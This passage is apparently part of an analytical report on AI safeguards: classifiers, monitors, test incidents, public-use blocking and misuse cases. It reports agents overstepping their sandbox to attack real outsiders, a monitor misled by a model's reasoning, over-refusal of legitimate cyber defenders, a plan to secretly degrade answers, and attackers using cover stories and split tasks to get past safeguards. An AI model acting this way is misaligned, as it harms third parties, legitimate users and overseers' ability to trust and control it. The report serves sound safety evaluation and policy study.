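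Anthropic therefore also scored the model's actions without the prompt. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. This is better evidence, though many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing the hacking it had been told to do. An agent that leaves its sandbox during a data engineering job might produce far fewer turns that look like an attack.

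The turns recorded after the first flag don't show what would have happened in live use, where a block would have changed the rest of the session. The model might have tried another approach, or a fallback model might have taken over with the earlier work still in its context. Anthropic also ran the check on its own product, using incidents it already knew about, and left out the fourth incident.

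Anthropic tested two other safeguards on the same transcripts. One was auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code that checks each proposed action before it runs. The other was an offline monitor, a model that searches transcripts afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
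| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions flagged |

Auto mode denies an action but lets the agent continue, so Anthropic could use replays to see what the models did after a denial. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic ran only a few replays, but they come closer to a live trial than the classifier check does, because the model could respond to the denial.

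The offline monitor's 1% is the most worrying figure in the table. The monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted its claim that everything was simulated, and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the reasoning was mistaken and misled the monitor. The reasoning did help with the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't described the harm it was causing.

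Kumari reports that Anthropic again said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident. The same limits apply, because AISI had also given the agents a hacking task.

Better monitoring during the tests would have helped, whether or not classifiers would have stopped the attack. AISI learned of the attack from general network monitoring three days after the behaviour began, and only because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer.

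### New rules for running such tests

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the principle behind most of the new rules: a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run its future evaluations without it. In August, AISI had planned a less strict rule requiring evaluators to justify each decision to grant access. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It has been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

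Anthropic now has monitors that halt a training or evaluation run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors caught this behaviour reliably in Anthropic's retrospective tests. Outside partners must meet requirements before they can run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. These requirements address a weakness in the earlier arrangement, in which one partner's configuration error affected exercises that Anthropic ran over several months.

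The company's alignment testing before a release now also includes, as a standard part, cyber exercises that mix signs of simulation with signs of reality and have no solution within their scope. It had never given a model such an exercise before. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries such as PyPI.

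Meta will require someone independent to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It will also have scenarios reviewed in advance and keep real company names out of them. Leaving out real names would also have helped with Opus 4.7.

The organisations set all of these rules themselves. Kumari describes an open letter, reported on October 13, in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries ask for industry-wide containment standards, a registry of serious incidents, and an initial period in which developers keep new frontier models off external networks. The scientists also argue that voluntary commitments may not be enough.

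## What happened in public use

A company learns about its classifiers' false positives mostly from user complaints, and about misses mostly from its own investigators. Users of Claude Fable 5 started complaining about false positives within a day.

### Fable 5's blocked biology questions

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026. The next day, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed the problem for that question, but it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic wrote in August that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

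Classifiers are hard to make precise in biology because useful research can look like weapons research. To develop the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom. Anthropic therefore gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so they also flag requests that are probably harmless. Fable 5's margin for cyber requests was much larger than in any earlier launch. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

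For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Patients can now ask about lab results, and students can ask about cells. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

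The 85% drop that Anthropic reported in August covered all biology fallbacks. In September, it gave the same figure for flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures aren't interchangeable, because a virologist's blocked question would count towards the August figure but not the September one.

Fable 5.1 still diverts penetration testing (attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission), so the hospital administrator's test script would probably still go to an Opus model.

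### Weakened answers that users couldn't see

Anthropic originally planned a different safeguard for requests about frontier AI development. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. The system card, as Willison (2026) quotes it, lists three methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations, or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the companies most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

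AI researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the plan "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

The plan affected little traffic, but the secrecy would have made its errors very hard to find. A user who sees a fallback notice can complain or try another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer will probably conclude that the model isn't good at the task. An outside researcher would record a score that is too low. Nobody would report the false positives, so Anthropic would have had to find them itself.

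### The 18-day suspension

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

A reported failure of the safeguards appears to have caused the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood it concerned a jailbreak. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

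The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. In its view, the jailbreak had worked only on requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Agentpedia, citing Axios, reports that the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw.

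Anthropic's comparison is a good argument, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere adds little danger. But Anthropic ran the comparison while it was trying to get its product back on sale. The results also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and someone else might have taken the technique further.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained another cyber classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged extra false alarms, and Mercor attributes Fable 5's lower score after the relaunch to them. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

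The industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity, which made the dispute harder to settle. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

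### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI measured false refusals among people whose work was certainly legitimate. They analysed 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls these outright refusals, but the paper's count also includes deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to use. The rate varied widely by task:

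| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but judging by the paper's percentages, there were only about ten of them.

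The researchers counted refusals with a program that looked for phrases such as "I can't help". In a check of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers only 35%, so Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds. This doesn't necessarily follow for the overall rate. The program agreed with the readers 80% of the time, which means that 35 of the 100 responses it flagged were not refusals and 5 of the 100 it passed were. If these error rates held for all the exchanges, the true rate would be:

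0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123, or 12.3%

The two kinds of error would almost cancel out, because the program passed far more responses than it flagged.

The study measured refusals in general and did not isolate classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three models came out in 2024, before Anthropic first deployed blocking classifiers, so alignment training probably caused most of the refusals. Newer models may refuse more or less often. The study still shows that turning off classifiers wouldn't necessarily stop a model from refusing defenders. Refusals matter most for defensive agents because an agent might leave a system exposed and report the job as done, whereas a student can rephrase a refused request.

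### Misuse that got through

The students' claims of authorisation counted against them, but a similar claim worked for the attackers described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group, which Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, although it sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work.

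Alignment training failed first, because the cover story worked on the model. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the attacks had started. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether a live classifier had missed the earlier requests. In the ten days after detection, the company banned the accounts it found and notified organisations the group had targeted. It later improved its cyber classifiers.

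Some misuse gives a classifier very little to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation and the sale of AI-generated ransomware, but also a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs fraudulently. A request for help with a job application looks the same whether or not the applicant is who they claim to be.

The company's latest threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, which CyberScoop describes as Russian-aligned. Other cases, summarised in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), show several layers failing:

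- A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for missiles and rockets, and spread the work over separate conversations so that no single prompt revealed the plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others. The company found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon.
- A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Closing his account didn't stop the system, because it ran on a local model.
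- A Russian-speaking hacker used stolen API keys, which let him send requests as if he were a legitimate customer.
- Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, relayed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fake accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, too few for any one account to stand out.

Only one misuse case in the report, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Attackers may also have chosen models with weaker safeguards. According to unwire.hk, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities, then switched to Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened its defences. Opus 4.6 has no classifiers that block cyber requests, as Anthropic noted when it launched Fable 5.

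### What the records leave out

Threat reports cover only misuse that someone noticed. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules, after automated safeguards or investigators identified them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that was most of the offenders or a small fraction. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be more attackers or better detection. Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude, not what they do with its answers or with other companies' models.

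Developers decide which cases to publish. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, not typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how often each layer fails. Developers also have a reason to prefer cases in which they caught the attacker. They can have good reasons to withhold details, too. In five biology cases, Anthropic didn't name the institutions, countries or pathogens. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't establish that any of them meant harm, so even a published case of misuse may be a false positive.

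Records of false positives have a different gap, because blocked users may leave. Suppose a product has 1,000 customers who each start ten sessions a week, and 40 of them are biologists who trigger a fallback in every session. The fallback rate is 400 out of 10,000 sessions, or 4%. If 30 of the biologists cancel, the rate falls to 100 out of 9,700, or about 1%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

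### Trusted access and its costs

Typing "I'm authorised" into a prompt doesn't prove that the user is authorised. Campbell recommends conveying authorisation to the system through a separate signal, as trusted access does.

Access programmes mainly disadvantage people who can't join or have to wait. Anthropic announced its biology programme at Fable 5's launch in June, but had enrolled only the first participants when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1, which has the more permissive safeguards, is so far available only to selected US organisations. A hospital in another country may face the same attackers but have to defend itself with a weaker model.

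Restricted access can also shut out testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic didn't let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had reported Mythos 5's attacks on real people only weeks earlier. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, but that doesn't fully explain the decision, because it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it.

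### Data retention and its costs

The Yemeni group's separate conversations and Moonshot's thousands of accounts show why Anthropic wants its 30-day logs. Investigators can also use them to review false positives and improve the classifiers.

Some customers can't accept the new retention rule. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that paid users of Anthropic's earlier models could opt out of data retention, an option regulated industries require. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the new rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored traffic and to log every time an employee looked at it, but a company whose own rules forbid outside storage would still have to use another model.

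In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on cloud servers controlled by the customer. Automated safeguards still check for misuse, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects confidential data, but the review is less effective if the person misusing the model also reviews the alerts. Anthropic plans to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention, so Anthropic lacks the records of their traffic that it would need to trace an attack spread over several weeks.

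## Judging a deployed system from both kinds of test

Tests with the classifiers off measure what a model could do for someone who got past them, and attack tests measure how hard it is to get past them. Neither result alone is enough to decide whether a company should release the model, because a very capable model may be safe enough behind strong safeguards, and weak safeguards matter little on a model that can't do much harm.

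### What each combination of results supports

The table adapts a scheme from Bowen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper argued that companies should report both results.

| | Safeguards strong in attack tests | Safeguards weak in attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Low dangerous capability with classifiers off** | Wide release, possibly including the weights | Release for now, but better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
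| **High dangerous capability with classifiers off** | Release on the company's own servers, with tight protection of the weights and great caution about letting customers fine-tune the model | No release until the safeguards improve |

The top left cell is the hardest to be sure of, because both kinds of test can make a model look safer than it is. Failed attempts can't prove that a model belongs there, however many are made, and a single working exploit or universal jailbreak can move it out.

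The same weights can also belong in different cells for different customers. At launch, Claude Fable 5 looked like a highly capable model with strong safeguards, at least against long cyberattacks by an agent. A customer with trusted access to Mythos 5 gets the same weights without the cyber classifiers. Protection then depends on how well Anthropic vetted the customer, the model's alignment training, and any monitoring.

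A model that gives dangerous results with classifiers off belongs in the bottom row of the table. News reports often place the public product in the bottom right cell from that result alone, but that placement also requires evidence that the safeguards are weak.

### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people or groups a year make a serious attempt to use a model for a cyberattack. Each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and those who succeed cause an average of $500,000 of damage that they couldn't have caused with other tools. All of these numbers are invented. The expected damage per year is:

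2,000 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million

If the chance of a bypass were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 million. At 0.1%, it would be $1 million.

Tests with the classifiers off help estimate the damage per successful attempt, and attack tests help estimate the chance that an attempt gets past the classifiers. The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate, because threat reports include only misuse that someone noticed.

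Since the numbers multiply, a more capable model can be the safer product. If a new model let attackers do five times as much damage, but better classifiers cut the chance of a bypass from 10% to 1%, the expected damage would halve. Anthropic's cyber results show a similar pattern. Mythos 5 produced working Firefox attacks ten times as often as Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's automated attacker completed only 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8. These changes would nearly cancel out in the formula, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different tasks and neither measured damage.

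Someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the classifiers. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that a state steals the weights and then causes $2 billion of damage, this adds $10 million a year to the expected damage, however good the classifiers are.

| Chance of bypass | Expected damage through bypasses | Expected damage through theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |
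| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |

Cutting the chance of a bypass from 10% to 1% lowers the total by 82%, but a further cut to 0.1% lowers the remaining total by only 45%. Even perfect classifiers would leave $10 million, so a company that had reached 0.1% would do better to spend its money on protecting the weights.

The average also doesn't show how successful attacks are spread over time. If each of the 2,000 attempts has an independent 1% chance, about 20 succeed in a typical year, and nearly always between 10 and 30. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that a universal jailbreak becomes public and works for everyone all year. The average is still 20, but most years have no successful attacks and a bad year has 2,000. A company facing this risk could go decades without a successful attack and wrongly conclude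 that its safeguards were nearly perfect. It would benefit most from finding and fixing a public jailbreak quickly.

### Whether misbehaviour with classifiers off counts against the product

The example covers people who misuse a model, but not a model that attacks someone on its own initiative, as agents did in AISI's July 2026 exercise. There are two opposing views of what such behaviour implies about a product that runs with its classifiers on.

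AISI says the test conditions in its own exercise don't represent products, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also argues that if the behaviour did occur, the product's classifiers and other safeguards would add protection that the tests lacked.

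The other view is that alignment training should still work when other safeguards fail, so a test without those safeguards is a fair test of the training. Anthropic accepts this too, writing in the same assessment that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

Whether the test conditions match a product depends on who is using it. Anthropic says its cyber tests with safeguards off match what trusted cyber customers get from Mythos 5. At launch, these customers were vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Defenders often attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so Anthropic's reassurance about ordinary use doesn't cover much of their work. AISI also warns that harm may come from agents in research or privileged-access settings, as well as from deliberate misuse of public models.

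AISI's exercise differed from public use in other ways besides the classifiers. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what is plausible for a trusted customer, not a measurement.

| Condition | AISI's exercise | A trusted cyber customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off or reduced |
| Internet access | Open | Often open, because tools and targets are online |
| Limits on targets | No instruction to leave outsiders alone | A contract usually names the targets, but someone has to put them in the prompt |
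| Permitted solution | Some prompts wrongly implied that there was none | A well-defended system may not have one |
| Live monitoring | None built for the exercise | Depends on the customer |

Such a customer could encounter any of these conditions, though probably not all at once, so the 21% rate at which Mythos 5 runs went wrong at AISI isn't an estimate of how often a trusted customer's agent would attack outsiders. But a customer who gives an agent a hard target, an internet connection and a vague prompt has good reason to take the result seriously.

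The classifiers would block or divert most hacking tasks for an ordinary Fable 5 user, so AISI's exercise is much less representative of ordinary use. The classifiers might not help when an agent oversteps during harmless work, as Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming jobs.

The first view is right that a test under unusual conditions can't show how often a product will misbehave, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the behaviour. A company that counts alignment training as a layer of protection can't disregard a test of that layer just because the other layers were off.

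Evaluators could learn more by changing one condition at a time. In a hacking exercise, they could leave the classifiers off and either add a clear list of permitted targets or close the internet connection, keeping everything else the same. Switching only the classifiers back on would reveal little, since they would probably flag the instructions before the agent had done anything. Anthropic's replays suggest that instructions matter, because a direct prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company.

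### The case for reporting both results

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' safety reports in early 2025, only OpenAI compared a model in detail before and after its safeguards.

| Company | Model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Only whether the model crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | None | Yes, but without specific refusal rates |
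| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 | None | A brief check of refusals |
| DeepSeek | V3 | None | None |

Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests, which reported no meaningful help to malicious users and didn't specify which version Meta had tested. Google's omission mattered because developers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, so they could easily remove its safeguards.

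The survey is old, and practice has since changed. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic published results from cyber tests run without safeguards and from tests that attacked the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues placed four models, all long since superseded, in their scheme to show how to use the two results together. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the released models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a guard model classified as unsafe.

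| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a score of 60% correct counted as dangerous, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe on OpenAI's servers. Claude and Gemini might be safe even if their weights were public. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be safe to release, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning for OpenAI's next model, and a test of capability alone would not have revealed them.

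These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the models. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The requests were also plain, so a model that refused them could still have been easy to jailbreak. The choice of limit matters as much as either measurement, and Bowen and colleagues don't claim that 60% or 80% is the right one.

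The best of the objections that Bowen and colleagues answer is based on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The objection is that a company can stop testing once it shows either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards reliably hold. They reply that the other result still helps with planning, since a harmless model's weak refusals will matter once its successor can do harm. Another reason to test both is that either argument can turn out to be wrong. A company that has tested only capability has no evidence about what would protect people if it had underestimated the model.

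Critics point out that capability results are only lower bounds, and Bowen and colleagues reply that policymakers should leave a safety margin. They also accept that a helpful-only model built just for testing would be dangerous if stolen, so the company would have to guard it closely.

They concede that their scheme mainly covers misuse and doesn't address misalignment. The incidents of 2026 show how much this leaves out. Mythos 5's attacks at AISI would not appear in a skill score or a refusal rate, because nobody had asked for them. A report on a model that works as an agent also needs to cover what the model does without being asked.

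Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give approved government bodies both sets of results and access to versions of the model without safeguards. The public would at least learn which thresholds the model had crossed. This is a sensible compromise because a full account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, but the public would have to rely on officials who have seen the evidence.

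### Mythos 5, biological weapons and stolen weights

Anthropic's hardest judgement about Mythos 5 was whether the model had crossed the threshold for new biological or chemical weapons. Its strongest single piece of evidence that the model had done so was the rice disease exercise, in which six biologists each worked for 16 hours with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

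Generalists took the top two places, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model cancelled out the experts' advantage. If expertise made no difference, this would happen one time in five, so the result fits that reading. But six teams are too few to rule out that the experts still had a moderate advantage.

However, experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it rarely came up with truly new approaches and sometimes carried out plans after identifying serious flaws in them. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory. It concluded that the model was near but below the threshold.

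The system card has a detailed section on attacks against the cyber classifiers but no such section for the biology classifiers, which Anthropic added to Fable 5 because of these results. Anthropic left it to a later report to explain more fully how much the biology classifiers reduce the risk. Readers can therefore check Anthropic's reasoning about capability better than its reasoning about the safeguards. Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

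Classifiers offer no protection against weight theft, and Anthropic admits that a determined state might steal its models' weights. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns well-funded teams, and states are the best funded of these and the most able to steal the weights. Classifiers are therefore least effective against one of the attackers that could benefit most from the model.

Anthropic does not believe that a state is more likely to get such access to Fable 5 than to other models on the market. This is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model does more damage if stolen. Keeping Fable 5 off the market would not have solved the problem, since a thief could still have taken the weights from Anthropic's servers.

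### What frameworks and the EU code require

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. It must publish a new risk analysis when a model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. But it may go into less detail about whether the model crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This saves work, but if the safeguards failed, outsiders would need those details to judge the danger.

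The European Union has more explicit rules on both measurements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security with these requirements for companies that sign it:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | Evaluators get suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and engineering support to fix refusals that lower its scores |
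| Safeguards | The company tests whether they work as planned, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, as thoroughly as its safety argument depends on them |
| Comparison | The company reports the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out |
| Different versions | The company describes how the versions it offers differ in safeguards and risk |
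| Weights | The company protects them against theft until it publishes or deletes them |
| After release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards |

Companies must also leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards. They don't have to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. They also don't have to give outsiders access after release if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

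In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues praised a draft of the code for requiring a comparison with and without safeguards, but feared that later drafts might drop the requirement. The final version kept it. By contrast, SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required reasonable care without explicitly requiring results both with and without safeguards.

The EU code has gaps. It gives evaluators a helpful-only model "if it exists", which doesn't clearly oblige a company to make one. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The code is also voluntary. According to a statement by its drafters in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it is a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and they wrote this chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act is binding and,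 as Bowen and colleagues note, lets authorities evaluate models directly.

After its incident, AISI recommended ways to make the test itself safer, such as designing the sandbox for the particular evaluation. Its recommendations don't cover what a developer should measure or report.

### What a report should state about configuration

A reader can place a result in the right row or column only if the report describes what the evaluators tested. A useful report would state:

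- **The model:** which version the evaluators used, whether it had its normal alignment training, and how often it refused.
- **The classifiers:** which categories they covered, which were on, and the date of the version, since companies update them between model releases.
- **The response to a flag:** whether the system blocked the request or used a fallback, which model took over, how many attempts this affected, and how the evaluators scored them.
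- **The access route:** whether the test used an app, the programming interface or trusted access, and which customers can get the same configuration.
- **The task:** what the prompt permitted, whether a permitted solution existed, and whether the model could reach the internet or real systems.
- **The effort:** how many attempts and how much time the evaluators or attackers had, and which tools they could use.
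- **The monitoring:** who or what was watching, and whether they could stop the model before it acted.

Most of this fits in a few lines. For Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, the summary could read: "The model had its alignment training, but its cyber classifiers were off. It had open internet access and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts were faulty, and there was no purpose-built live monitoring. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs."
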